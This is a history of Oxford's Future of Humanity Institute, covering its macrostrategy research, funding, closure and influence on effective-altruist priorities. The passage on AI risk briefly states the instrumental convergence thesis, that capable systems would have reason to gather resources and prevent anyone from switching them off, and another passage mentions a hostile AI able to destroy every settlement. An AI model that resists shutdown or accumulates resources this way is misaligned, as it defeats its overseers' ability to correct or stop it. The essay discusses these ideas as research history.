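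FHI's mission statement changed at about the same time as its vocabulary. Since 2008, FHI had promised excellent scholarship, or careful thinking, about "big-picture questions". After redesigning its website in 2016, it said its mission was "to shed light on crucial considerations for humanity's future." A longer mission statement on the same site kept the 2008 wording almost unchanged.

In 2017, after about a year, FHI replaced the new statement with a promise to explore "what we can do now to ensure a long flourishing future". Its definition of macrostrategy early that year still included crucial considerations, but the search for them, briefly the stated purpose of the whole institute, was now mainly the speciality of one part of it. Sandberg thinks the goals stayed fairly clear throughout, and the successive statements do read more like changes of emphasis than of direction.

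In the 2019 notice, FHI divided macrostrategy into developing "better intellectual tools" for connecting present actions with long-term outcomes, and applying those tools to the uncertainties that matter most to well-meaning decision-makers. The applied work included a list of "top funding ideas" for improving the long-term future, which FHI staff drew up in 2016 and presented to a large foundation, some major donors and a government agency. FHI reported that funders had already adopted some of the ideas, but did not name the ideas or the funders.

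The fullest version of the agenda comes from October 2020, when the Future of Humanity Institute was recruiting macrostrategists at three levels of seniority. It listed eight areas. Three were about AI: the capabilities of AI systems, the ethics of using them, and which digital minds might be conscious or have moral status. The others were:

- surveillance and its role in preventing existential risks
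- philosophical foundations, including infinite ethics and cluelessness
- "grand futures", meaning the physical limits of what an advanced civilization could do
- principles and institutions that help people cooperate
- nanotechnology

FHI was willing to consider physicists, lawyers, behavioural geneticists and specialists in macrohistory, the study of history's largest patterns. Shortlisted candidates had to write 1,000 words on a question of their choice, explaining why it was important and how they would answer it.

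### Choosing topics and giving them away

The writing task resembles the way FHI said it chose topics. In the institute's first progress report, from April 2006, Bostrom called the agenda "opportunistic" and said FHI would concentrate on questions that were "amenable to analysis" and whose answers would most improve humanity's ability to navigate its future. The 2016 criteria added neglectedness, because one more team adds little when fifty capable teams are already studying a question, however important it is. Sandberg credits the effective altruism movement with encouraging FHI to choose topics by how much work would go undone without the institute.

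Human enhancement was one topic that entered and later left FHI's agenda. The institute's first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was part of an EU-funded study of the ethics of improving human abilities. The Oxford researchers worked on memory, attention and intelligence, and published papers, reports and books. By 2010 the public and other academics were still very interested in enhancement, but FHI had concluded that its likely effects over the coming years were small compared with those of catastrophic risks and AI. Sandberg and a few others continued with related work, but the institute turned to other topics, and its largest change of priorities was the shift to AI risk.

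FHI held a workshop in 2007 on copying a brain's workings into a computer, and published a technical roadmap in 2008. The field remained small, but many of the original participants returned to Oxford in 2023 to review their progress. Sandberg says that many of the hopes of 2007 had become practical reality by then.

Some topics left FHI for reasons other than their readiness, contrary to what Sandberg implies when he compares the institute to a greenhouse. The study of AI governance began as an FHI programme in 2017 and grew into its largest team, then became an independent organization, the Centre for the Governance of AI, in 2021 to escape the philosophy faculty's restrictions. Funding also influenced which topics FHI took up, since academic funders paid for much of the early work on enhancement. A critic could therefore argue that the orderly sequence of choosing topics, opening them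 up and handing them on was partly constructed in hindsight.

### Trajectories and backups

*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (2019) grew out of a visiting post that Sandberg held in Gothenburg in 2017. Seth Baum was the lead author, and most of the 14 authors worked outside FHI. They asked whether to think of the future as a sum of separate events or as a path, and sorted possible paths into four types, in which civilization stays roughly as it is, suffers a catastrophe, transforms itself through technology, or spreads into space. They concluded that civilization is unlikely to stay as it is into the distant future, partly because the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. They also concluded that some present actions may affect which of the other paths it takes.

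This is a classification, not a forecast. It becomes more useful for comparing ways to change a path, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, later developed a general framework for such comparisons. Suppose civilization lasts 1,000 years and is worth t units in year t, for a total value of 1,000²/2 = 500,000. Now suppose a project brings all progress forward by ten years, so that year t is worth t + 10.

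If an outside event such as an asteroid ends civilization in year 1,000 regardless, the project adds 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 units. But if civilization ends because people eventually invent something fatal, they now invent it ten years sooner. The total becomes

990²/2 + 10 × 990 = 499,950,

which is 50 less than before. Someone who only listed the benefits that arrive earlier would approve of the project in both cases. Its sign depends on what causes the end, which is easy to overlook when thinking about one event at a time.

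Lasting much longer than 1,000 years may be possible in principle. Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong's *Indefinite Survival through Backup Copies* (2012) considers something that keeps copies of itself in different places, such as a digital mind or a civilization with several settlements. The paper predates the word "macrostrategy", but Sandberg's report includes it under that term.

Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of being destroyed in any century, independently of the others, and lost copies are replaced from the survivors. With two copies, the chance of losing both in a given century is 0.1² = 1%. The chance that any copy remains after 1,000 centuries is then 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. A larger fixed number of copies would last longer, but all of them would still eventually be lost.

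Now let the number of copies grow, so that in century t there are 2 + 2 log₁₀ t of them, rounded up. The chance of losing them all in century t is at most

0.1^(2 + 2 log₁₀ t) = 0.01/t².

The risk is 1% in the first century, 0.01% in the tenth and 0.0001% in the hundredth. Added up over all future centuries, the risks come to less than 1.7%, so there is more than a 98% chance of surviving forever. The number of copies would need to grow only very slowly, reaching just 14 after a million centuries.

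It can't be much slower, though. With 1 + log₁₀ t copies, the risk in century t is about 0.1/t. The sum 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …) grows without limit, so eventual destruction is certain.

The benefit of having more copies depends on their failing independently. If there is also a 0.1% chance each century of a disaster that destroys every copy at once, the chance of lasting 10,000 centuries is at most one in 22,000, no matter how many copies there are. A hostile AI that could reach every settlement would be such a disaster. If the aim of settling other planets is to protect humanity, the number of settlements therefore matters less than whether one cause could destroy them all.

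### Dissolving the Fermi paradox

Other civilizations might offer evidence about humanity's chances. Robin Hanson, an economist and FHI associate, argued that something, which he called the Great Filter, must stop nearly all lifeless matter from turning into a civilization that spreads visibly through space. If the filter is an early step, such as the origin of life, humanity has already passed it. If it comes later, most civilizations like ours destroy themselves or otherwise fail to spread, and we should expect to do the same.

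In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord questioned how surprising it is that we see no sign of alien civilizations. Researchers usually estimate the number of civilizations by multiplying best guesses for the rate of star formation, the share of planets that develop life and several other factors. The result is often large, which makes the lack of any sign seem paradoxical. But a single best guess for each factor leaves out the uncertainty, which is enormous for some factors, particularly the origin of life.

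A simplified example shows the difference this makes. Suppose our galaxy has 100 billion stars, and the chance that a given star produces a civilization is either one in a billion or one in a million billion, depending on how hard it is for life to begin. If we think the two are equally likely, the average chance is about one in two billion, which gives an average of 50 civilizations. Even so, there is a 50% chance that life is hard to start, in which case the galaxy is almost certainly empty apart from us.

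Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used probability distributions that covered the range of scientific uncertainty for each factor in the Drake equation. After accounting for the fact that no alien civilisations have been detected, they put the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at 53–99.6%, and in the observable universe at 39–85%. The ranges are wide because they cover different models of how the lack of detections counts as evidence.

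This affects how worried we should be about the future. Continuing the example, suppose that before looking at the sky we gave a 10% probability to the idea that civilizations practically always destroy themselves before they become visible. If we knew that life starts easily, the silence would make us almost certain of it, because otherwise we would expect to see about 100 civilizations. But if life may be hard to start, there are two ways to get a silent sky:

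- Life is hard to start (probability 0.5), and the sky is silent whether or not civilizations destroy themselves.
- Life starts easily and civilizations destroy themselves (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05).

The probability of silence is 0.55. The probability that civilizations destroy themselves is still 0.1, and if they do, there is always silence. Observing silence should therefore raise our estimate that they destroy themselves from 10% to 0.1/0.55, or about 18%, which is still far from certain.

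Sandberg says the work also motivates a more diligent search for life in our solar system that evolved separately from life on Earth. In the example, finding such life would show that life is not hard to start and raise the 18% to nearly 100%. The real conclusion would be weaker, since the difficult step might be the evolution of complex cells or intelligence. Still, a fossil microbe on Mars could be very bad news, and this strange implication explains why macrostrategists spent time on astronomy. It is less clear what anyone should do differently after such a discovery, because general alarm about self-destruction doesn't identify which technology to worry about.

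### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys any civilization that discovers it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, but Bostrom thought this was mostly luck, because nobody knows what a technology can do before inventing it.

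He illustrated this by imagining that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make. Real ones need uranium or plutonium that only a large industrial effort can produce. If people could have released the same energy by passing a current through some metal between sheets of glass, anyone with a grudge could have destroyed a city. If one person in a million would do it, a world of eight billion people would have 8,000 attackers, and eight would succeed even if the police stopped 99.9% of them.

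Bostrom described other kinds of vulnerability that don't require a murderous individual. Powerful states might gain so much from striking first that even cautious leaders would do it. Millions of ordinary people might each do a little damage, as they would through carbon emissions if the climate were much more sensitive. Or scientists might accidentally set off a disaster in an experiment everybody believed was safe.

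The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make devastation extremely likely unless civilization leaves what Bostrom called the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent small groups from doing serious illegal harm, the world can't reliably solve problems that require every state to cooperate, and people have a wide variety of motives. He set the threshold for devastation at the death of 15% of the world's population, or a halving of world economic output for more than a decade, so not every case would be an existential catastrophe.

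He considered four possible solutions. Restricting technology in general looked impractical and costly, and changing human motives so that no one would be willing to do great harm looked very hard. That left extremely effective policing, which might mean monitoring everybody all the time, and strong global governance.

Bostrom did not claim to know that the hypothesis was true. But if there are black balls in the urn, the ability to introduce intensive surveillance quickly is more valuable than most people think. The same ability could help a tyrant stay in power forever, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. If black balls pose a 5% risk and surveillance would prevent 90% of it, surveillance would reduce total risk only if it created less than a 4.5% risk of permanent tyranny. Nobody has good estimates of either risk, so the argument gives opponents of surveillance a reason to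 reconsider but does not show that they are wrong.

FHI had already begun practical work on the question in 2016, when researchers and about half a dozen volunteers started a project on surveillance and "structured transparency". Structured transparency means using technology to reveal the information people need for some purpose while keeping the rest private. For example, an inspector might learn whether a laboratory is making a dangerous virus without seeing its other work. Researchers including Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe published a paper on structured transparency in 2020, the same year the macrostrategy team listed surveillance as an area for recruitment. Of the four pieces of work, Bostrom's hypothesis most clearly led to research on what to build.

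### Grants and growth

For its first decade FHI had little money. It began with three paid researchers besides Bostrom. According to Sandberg, about 60% of its funding between 2005 and 2016 came from the Oxford Martin School, 20% from the insurer Amlin and 20% from private donors. At the end of 2016 it had around 24 people, including research associates and support staff.

Open Philanthropy (2017), by then a large funder of work on catastrophic risks, recommended a general support grant of £1,620,452 to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in March of that year. FHI could decide how to use the money and put most of it into reserves, explaining that this would let it hire more flexibly and depend less on large academic grants for particular projects.

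A much larger package followed in 2018. Good Ventures, the foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, gives the amount as up to £13,328,434 over three years, partly conditional on successful hiring. That was up to about £4.4 million a year for an institute that had expected to spend £1.3 million in 2017. According to Sandberg, the donation behind the package was then the largest in the philosophy faculty's history.

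Macrostrategy was one of the package's purposes, but Open Philanthropy says the largest parts were for a training programme, biosecurity research and AI governance. Similarly, the newest entries on the Future of Humanity Institute's list of publications include a few macrostrategy works, such as *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, but most are about AI, vaccines or pandemics.

Owen Cotton-Barratt led FHI's training programme, the Research Scholars Programme. Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff, plus interns and visitors. Researchers could start their own subgroups and run them with wide autonomy. Sandberg remembers research meetings with standing room only, and often not reaching his office because colleagues drew him into conversation on the way.

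### The freeze and the closure

In 2020 the philosophy faculty stopped FHI from raising money or hiring. The macrostrategy team's call for applications closed that October. Lead researchers and most of the junior ones left. Sandberg says much of the 2018 money remained unspent because the faculty had too little administrative capacity to hire and then imposed the freeze.

According to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute*, Open Philanthropy made a $400,000 grant in November 2021 for the institute's administrative costs, paid through a separate charity. From 2022 FHI could no longer update its website. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Bostrom left Oxford that year and, according to his website, is the founder and principal researcher of the Macrostrategy Research Initiative.

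The people involved have explained the closure differently. In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed growing "administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Sandberg writes of "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". One FHI administrator jokingly defined a unit of work, the Oxford, as reading and writing 308 emails, which is what it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

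Sandberg also admits that FHI invested too little in university politics to build a stable relationship with the faculty, and that it several times made serious missteps in communicating with other parts of the university because it misjudged how people would take its messages. He also thinks it "somewhat failed" to replace its informal early structure with one suited to a larger organization. These admissions make his account more believable, but it is still an insider's. He describes the report as neither unbiased nor complete, and nearly all the detail about the dispute comes from him and his colleagues. The funders' records support what he says about the grants, but there is no comparable record from the faculty to check what he says about the delays or to show what its administrators thought of managing dozens of people on short contracts.

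In spring 2024, the student newspaper Cherwell published *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, in which a university spokesperson called the closure a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers for an important contribution. The spokesperson gave no reason for the closure. Bostrom, by contrast, described a "pressure to conform".

Cherwell also reported on racist comments in a 1996 email by Bostrom, which became public in early 2023. He apologized, but the institute faced a backlash. The philosopher Émile Torres, who had co-written the trajectories paper and later become a critic of longtermism, called FHI's work a "noxious ideology" and "eugenics on steroids".

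The scandal over the email cannot have caused the freeze, which began more than two years earlier. It could have influenced the decision in late 2023 not to renew contracts, as could Sam Bankman-Fried's conviction that November, but no one at Oxford has publicly said that either did. Neither FHI's closing statement nor Sandberg's history of the final years mentions the email.

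## Case histories: arguments that changed effective-altruist priorities

By the time FHI closed, arguments that its researchers had made or debated were influencing where effective altruists worked and gave money. It is harder to say how much the arguments mattered, because the same people were also responding to events, their friends and what funders would support.

### Astronomical waste

In 2003, someone who wanted to do as much good as possible would usually have looked for ways to help people already alive, for instance by fighting poverty or disease. Faster technological progress was welcome mainly because it would make those people richer and healthier. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that a utilitarian should care far more about whether and when civilization spreads through space.

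Our galaxy belongs to the Virgo Supercluster, which has about 10¹³ stars. Bostrom used an estimate that an advanced civilization could get 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star, and assumed that simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷. The number of people who could live there at once is then

(10¹³ × 10⁴²) / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸.

If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay prevents 10³⁸ lives, which Bostrom gives as about 10²⁹ a second. Someone who doubts that simulated people would be people can count only biological humans. With ten billion of them around each star, a second's delay still prevents more than ten trillion lives. On these figures, speeding up technology even slightly seems to do more good than almost any charity.

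However, galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could hasten or delay settlement by years or decades at most. If the stars would support people at a constant rate for a billion years, a ten-million-year delay would lose a hundredth of the total value, about as much as raising the chance of settlement by one percentage point would gain. Bostrom says that reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. A utilitarian should therefore choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed.

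A utilitarian who cares only about people already alive gets a different answer. If none of them will live to see space settled, extinction would deprive six billion people of perhaps 40 years each. Bostrom calls that a large disaster, but comparable with poverty or disease. If new medicine might keep some of them alive long enough, this utilitarian also has a reason to hurry. Suppose everyone alive when the medicine arrives gains an enormously long life. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would secure that gain for 60 million people in expectation, but a year's delay would deny it to the roughly 55 million who died each year at the time. A percentage point of safety is then worth about one year of delay, rather than the ten million years it is worth if future people also count.

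Sandberg calls Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" foundational and says it prompted FHI to investigate how vast the future could be. Bostrom presented the argument to effective altruists in San Francisco in August 2015, according to EA Global's *Nick Bostrom* (2015). Longtermists who use the phrase "astronomical waste" usually mean the loss from never settling space rather than the loss from settling it late, as EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes. They accept Bostrom's conclusion about safety but have mostly forgotten his argument that each second of delay loses lives.

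The paper's effect on funding is harder to trace. According to EA Funds, the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported people working on risks to humanity's future, made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, worth just under $35 million. Its donors had reason to agree with Bostrom, but they could have reached the same priority through Parfit, who argued in 1984 that extinction would be far worse than almost any other disaster, without relying on how many stars humanity might settle. Bostrom's main addition was a numerical comparison between reducing extinction risk and avoiding delays in space settlement.

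That exchange rate moved safety above speed as a priority. It also meant that some technologies that had seemed beneficial were harmful. Settling space sooner is still good if it adds no risk, but a ten-year gain is worth only one part in 100 million of the total value. A technology that speeds up settlement by ten years therefore does harm if it adds a larger risk than that.

### The turn to AI risk

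Human enhancement was a major focus of FHI's first years. According to Sandberg, FHI at first saw AI mostly as something that could radically amplify human capabilities. Its researchers worried about the dangers too, but AI risk was not yet a core part of their academic work.

In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk in general, but its chapter on AI kept growing until it became *Superintelligence*. By then, FHI researchers had formalized two claims that already circulated among people worried about AI. The orthogonality thesis holds that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that systems with very different goals would have reason to do some of the same things, such as gathering resources and preventing anyone from switching them off. If both are right, a very intelligent system will not necessarily behave well, and dangerous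 behaviour may be common unless designers prevent it.

FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on technical AI safety in 2011 and 2012, while its work on enhancement was winding down. The arguments about AI only partly explain the decline in enhancement work. Sandberg adds that the academic debate on enhancement had settled into fixed positions, which left less to discover.

Funding followed in 2015, when FHI researchers received $1.8 million in the first grant round of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies. Open Philanthropy made grants in 2017 and 2018, the second much larger. In 2026 EA Funds announced that the Long-Term Future Fund was closing and launched a Transformative AI Fund, which for now supports work on biological and nuclear risks only where they overlap with AI.

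For FHI, the argument seems to have come before the evidence. In the institute's early days, most mainstream thinkers did not think AI was advancing quickly, so visible progress cannot explain why its researchers took the danger seriously. Others needed more than the argument. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, attended the seminars on the draft of Bostrom's book in 2012 and 2013 and thought they were "pie-in-the-sky". He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the book's influence had proved him wrong, and cited the "crazy advances" in AI as one reason for focusing on it himself. Similarly, Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* explains more than $1 million of grants by saying that the risks are "no longer hypothetical".

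### Did the warnings speed up AI?

Anyone who explains why superintelligence would be dangerous has to explain how powerful it would be. Some readers may conclude that they should build it. Others may conclude that careful people should build it before careless people do, as in the reply about irresponsible developers in Bostrom's nanotechnology ladder. Warnings about AI could therefore have brought the danger closer. FHI researchers knew about part of this problem, since Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled competing AI projects in *Racing to the Precipice* and showed that a winner-takes-all contest could push them to rush.

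There is some evidence that this happened. Demis Hassabis, a founder of the new company DeepMind, spoke at FHI's first AI conference in January 2011, where Bostrom's draft circulated. Elon Musk publicly recommended *Superintelligence* in 2014 and helped found OpenAI the following year. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, hoping to influence how it handled safety. Several OpenAI staff who put more weight on safety left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI, though Altman was partly teasing a critic, which weakens the remark as evidence.

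However, much of the technical progress came from people with other motives. A neural network from the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, two years before *Superintelligence* came out. Google bought DeepMind a few months before the book appeared, and Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Video-game hardware makers had already developed suitable chips. With so much money to be made, other companies would probably have built large models before long.

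The warnings also had benefits. Many AI practitioners once doubted that AI safety involved any real science, and Sandberg says FHI members helped establish the subject by publishing at AI conferences. If the resulting research cut the risk of catastrophe by three percentage points, while faster development and fiercer competition added four, the warnings did harm overall. Nobody can estimate either effect precisely enough to rule out the reverse, in which case the warnings did good.

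It seems fairly clear that the warnings influenced who built advanced AI, since two of the leading companies began partly in response to them. It is much less clear how much they affected its timing. The arguments and later events moved AI safety up effective altruists' list of priorities, but it is still uncertain whether publicizing the danger has done more good than harm.

### From veganism to insects

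The EA Forum illustrates a deliberation ladder with an altruist who becomes a vegan out of concern for factory-farmed animals. The altruist then encounters the logic of the larder, the argument that eating meat gives animals lives they would not otherwise have had, because farmers would breed far fewer animals if people stopped eating meat. The altruist goes back to eating meat, but later decides that farm animals' lives contain more suffering than happiness, and becomes a vegan again.

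The phrase comes from Henry Salt, an English animal campaigner who attacked the argument in 1914. The writer Leslie Stephen had defended it by saying that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig. Salt replied that a pig who never exists has no interests, a position close to a person-affecting view.

Someone who does count possible animals can write the effect of going vegan as −nw, where n is the number of animals that farmers no longer breed and w is the average value of their lives. The effect is good if w is negative and bad if w is positive. Each of the altruist's two changes of diet comes from a different opinion about w. It could easily be positive for cows on good pasture and negative for chickens in a crowded shed.

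Unlike the imaginary altruist on the ladder, large funders found a way to avoid the question. Open Philanthropy's early grants for farm animals, in 2016, paid for campaigns to make companies stop buying eggs from caged hens. These campaigns raise each hen's welfare (w) and leave the number of hens (n) roughly the same. For 100 hens, moving w from −5 to −3 is worth 200, and so is moving it from +3 to +5. Funders mostly justified the grants by how many hens they would help per dollar, but the choice also holds up well if people are unsure about w.

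In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a science of animal welfare that would study which animals can feel, whether their lives are good on balance, and how people could improve them. He argued that suffering in nature probably exceeds enjoyment, largely because many species produce far more young than can survive. Suppose a fish lays 1,000 eggs and two of the young reach adulthood. If each early death is worth −1 and each adult life +50, the total is 100 − 998 = −898. Each adult life would have to be worth at least +499 to make up for the deaths.

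In 2019 Zach Groff and Ng found a mistake in the mathematics of the 1995 paper. The corrected model doesn't imply that suffering must exceed enjoyment. The concern about early deaths remains, but it depends on how much a very young animal can feel, which varies between species and is often unknown.

Whether it is better to avoid meat could depend on how farming affects wild insects. Suppose that growing feed for one person's meat takes land that would otherwise support 100,000 more insects, and that the person eats 25 chickens a year. If there is a 1% chance that insects are sentient, and a sentient insect matters a thousandth as much as a chicken, the lost insects count for as much as one chicken. If the chance is 10% and a sentient insect matters a hundredth as much, they count for 100 chickens and outweigh the 25 eaten. Eating meat would then be good if insects' lives are bad, because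 it prevents those lives, and bad otherwise. These figures are invented, and researchers disagree about the real ones by several powers of ten.

People have mostly responded by paying for research. Wild Animal Initiative, which began in 2019, supports scientists who study wild animals' welfare, and a few other groups study insects. Most of the money that effective altruists give to help animals still goes to farmed animals. New donations also don't always mean that an argument has persuaded someone. EA Funds thinks its Animal Welfare Fund has recently raised significant funds mainly because Karolina Sarek began to lead it full time and hired a good team.

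The arguments about insects and wild animals have changed how much people think may be at stake, but they have only modestly changed how high donors rank these animals among their priorities. The larder argument can change whether eating meat counts as good or bad, but there is little evidence that it changed what funders did.

### Digital minds

Most people who worried about AI before 2014 were concerned about what it might do to humans. In his 2014 talk, Bostrom suggested that parts of an AI system might themselves matter morally. He mentioned reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn from rewards and penalties, and other processes inside a larger system. If these processes have even slight moral status and computers run them in huge numbers, they could together matter more than humans and animals.

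It isn't obvious how to count computer processes that might have experiences. In a 2006 paper, Bostrom asked whether running the same computation twice produces twice as much experience. Sandberg reports that the answer depends on how the copies run, and that there could be a fractional amount of an experience. A billion identical runs might therefore count for much less than a billion different ones. Even a correct count wouldn't show whether the processes enjoy or suffer from what they do, so people still wouldn't know whether to want more of them or fewer.

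In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Shulman and Bostrom argued that some digital minds could be "super-beneficiaries", able to get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. A mind that ran 1,000 times as fast as a human brain, for example, could have 1,000 years of experience in one year. A strict utilitarian might then want to give such minds all resources, but Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that giving them 99.99% would be nearly as good by the utilitarian's standard. If the economy had grown enormously, the remaining 0.01% could still make every human very rich.

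FHI started a programme on digital minds, led by the philosopher Robert Long. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Long and others published a method for assessing AI systems against scientific theories of consciousness. Long later helped found Eleos AI, a non-profit that studies AI welfare, and co-wrote *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024). One of his co-authors, Kyle Fish, joined Anthropic that year to work on the subject. Anthropic announced a research programme on model welfare in April 2025, and in August it let some of its Claude models end persistently abusive conversations.

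So a fairly short chain of people connects FHI's research with a company's policy, though the subject also became easier to take seriously once millions of people were talking to chatbots. Anthropic's measure, which lets a finished model leave a conversation, protects something different from what Bostrom described in 2014. It does not help a learning process if that process suffers during training, and no company is known to have reorganized its training to protect such processes.

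Donors still spend little on digital sentience. EA Funds expects it to be among a small minority of grants from its Transformative AI Fund, which started with about $1 million. So far, the argument has made the possible stakes of AI development look larger but has hardly changed the priorities of developers or funders.

### The hinge of history and the case for waiting

Parfit wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill (2019) reported that many longtermists he knew seemed to think there was a more than 30% chance that the present century is the hinge. If they were right, they had a strong reason to spend their money soon.

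In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) argued that the present is probably not the most influential time in history. He measured a time's influence by the good a donor can expect to do by spending a given amount directly rather than investing it. If later people will have better opportunities or know more, a donor should pass the money on to them. At a real return of 5% a year, an investment grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. Since the future could last for billions of years, waiting two centuries would lose very little of it.

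MacAskill's main argument starts from base rates. If a trillion trillion people will ever live, and you know nothing else about your place among them, your chance of being one of the million most influential is one in a million trillion. With only 100 trillion people, it is one in 100 million. Raising that to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times as likely if you are one of those million people as if you are not. A borderline significant result from a good medical trial provides a factor of about three. MacAskill thought it more likely that longtermists had made a mistake, perhaps because people notice the events of their own time more easily than those of the past or future.

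MacAskill also used the example of an educated European in 1600, who believed witches could summon storms, accepted slavery and could have done nothing about an approaching asteroid. He thinks this person should have left money to us instead of trying to do good directly. If knowledge keeps improving, we should probably leave money to our successors. He granted that the present is unusual, since everyone lives on one planet and the economy is growing faster than it can for long. But both could remain true for centuries, so they are no reason to spend everything now.

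Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replied that MacAskill had changed the question. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity will survive and settle the stars, while Parfit thought the present was decisive because humanity might not survive. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last. The chance of being among the million most influential people from now on is then at least

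0.1 × (1,000,000 / 7,700,000,000),

or about one in 77,000. To get from there to one in ten, you would need evidence with a factor of about 8,600, which is still a lot but far less than ten million.

Mogensen also doubted that anyone can separate spending from investing. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting new altruists as an investment, but seems to count changing a society's values as spending. One natural definition of investing is using resources now for the sake of a distant result. By that definition, nearly everything a longtermist does is an investment, which leaves no real choice between spending and investing.

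The case for waiting did influence some funding. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, modelled funders who differ in patience and found that, in the simplest cases, the more patient ones spend nothing early on. Trammell's earlier research on the timing of gifts inspired the charity Founders Pledge to study the subject, and it then launched a fund that may wait years, decades or centuries for an exceptional opportunity. The fund began with $1 million, according to Founders Pledge's *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*, and its *Patient Philanthropy Fund* puts the figure at $3,249,320. Each year the fund makes one small grant for practice. The three listed so far total $9,993, and the latest was $5,393 to METR to measure how fast AI is improving.

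In this case the argument clearly caused the change, but the sums are small. Another Founders Pledge fund spent more than 100 times as much on frontier AI in the first half of 2026.

### What fast AI progress did to the argument

By 2025 MacAskill took seriously the idea that human-level AI could arrive within three to five years. He told 80,000 Hours that he had spent several years informally comparing two approaches to forecasting. One assumes that the present is ordinary and broad trends will continue, while the other looks at how a particular process works, such as the exponential spread of a virus. He thought people using the second approach had done better on Covid-19, solar power and AI. He also argued that the next five to ten years are special because AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once.

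This is better evidence than he had in 2020, but it hardly amounts to a factor of ten million. MacAskill wishes he had kept a formal record of the comparison, since people remember successful predictions more easily than failed ones. He also says superforecasters do not share many of his views. Someone who prefers Mogensen's starting point needs less evidence to reach the same conclusion.

If the critical period is only a few years away, there seems to be little reason to save for centuries. But in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill makes a new argument for saving. He suggests that philanthropists should spend most of their money during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly improve AI. Investments might plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold before then, and AI workers could do jobs that charities now struggle to fill. He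 thinks the case is much weaker for small donors, and accepts that long waits might change what donors care about.

In August 2026, the grantmaking organization Manifund replied to MacAskill in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. MacAskill had estimated that a large donor might want to spend 5% of its budget before the end of 2029, and Manifund thinks 30–50% would be better. It points out that many other donors also hold their wealth in AI companies. Suppose you could give $1 billion now and provide half of all the relevant funding. If you wait until your money has grown tenfold, other donors' money may have grown too, and your $10 billion might be part of $1 trillion a year. Your share would then have fallen from 50% to 1%, which would reduce your impact if impact depends on your share of the total.

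Anthropic's rise supports both MacAskill's view and Manifund's. In December 2025, *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* argued for giving sooner because Anthropic's staff might soon have billions to donate, and mentioned a possible valuation of $300 billion. At that valuation, an early investor who had waited to give would have done very well, as MacAskill would expect, but so would many other likely donors, as Manifund would expect.

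Some donors have already acted. *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* explains that Kaufman and his wife had given away half their income since 2014 but drew on savings to give 81% in 2025, because they thought the introduction of very powerful AI was at a critical stage. EA Funds likewise wants to help new organizations start before more money arrives. It cites an estimate that AI wealth could add $37–100 billion a year to what donors intend to give, and doubts that enough organizations exist to use the money well.

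These considerations affect whether donors rank a project today above a larger one later, and by how much, but not whether the projects themselves are good. The original argument favoured waiting for generations. Rapid progress in AI seems to have done more than Mogensen's objections to shorten that wait to a few years.

It has also made the distinction between spending and investing more important. MacAskill thinks the best use of money now may often be whatever will help donors give more, and more effectively, at the critical time. Manifund replies that ordinary grants already do much of this, because new organizations need time to work out what to do and to earn trust. A grant that starts such an organization in 2026 can therefore count as either spending or investment, which is the difficulty Mogensen raised in 2022.

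## Successors: global priorities research and AI macrostrategy

MacAskill, Mogensen and Trammell, who argued about the hinge of history and about when to give, all worked at or with the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), a second Oxford centre. GPI belonged to the same faculty as FHI but aimed to turn questions about the far future into ordinary academic papers. It closed in July 2025. The most active successors are now small organizations outside universities, and they mainly study AI.

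### From a policy project to an institute

In the mid-2010s FHI ran the Global Priorities Project with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement. The project's researchers, including Owen Cotton-Barratt, who later led FHI's training programme, studied how to compare causes and briefed policymakers on risks from new technologies.

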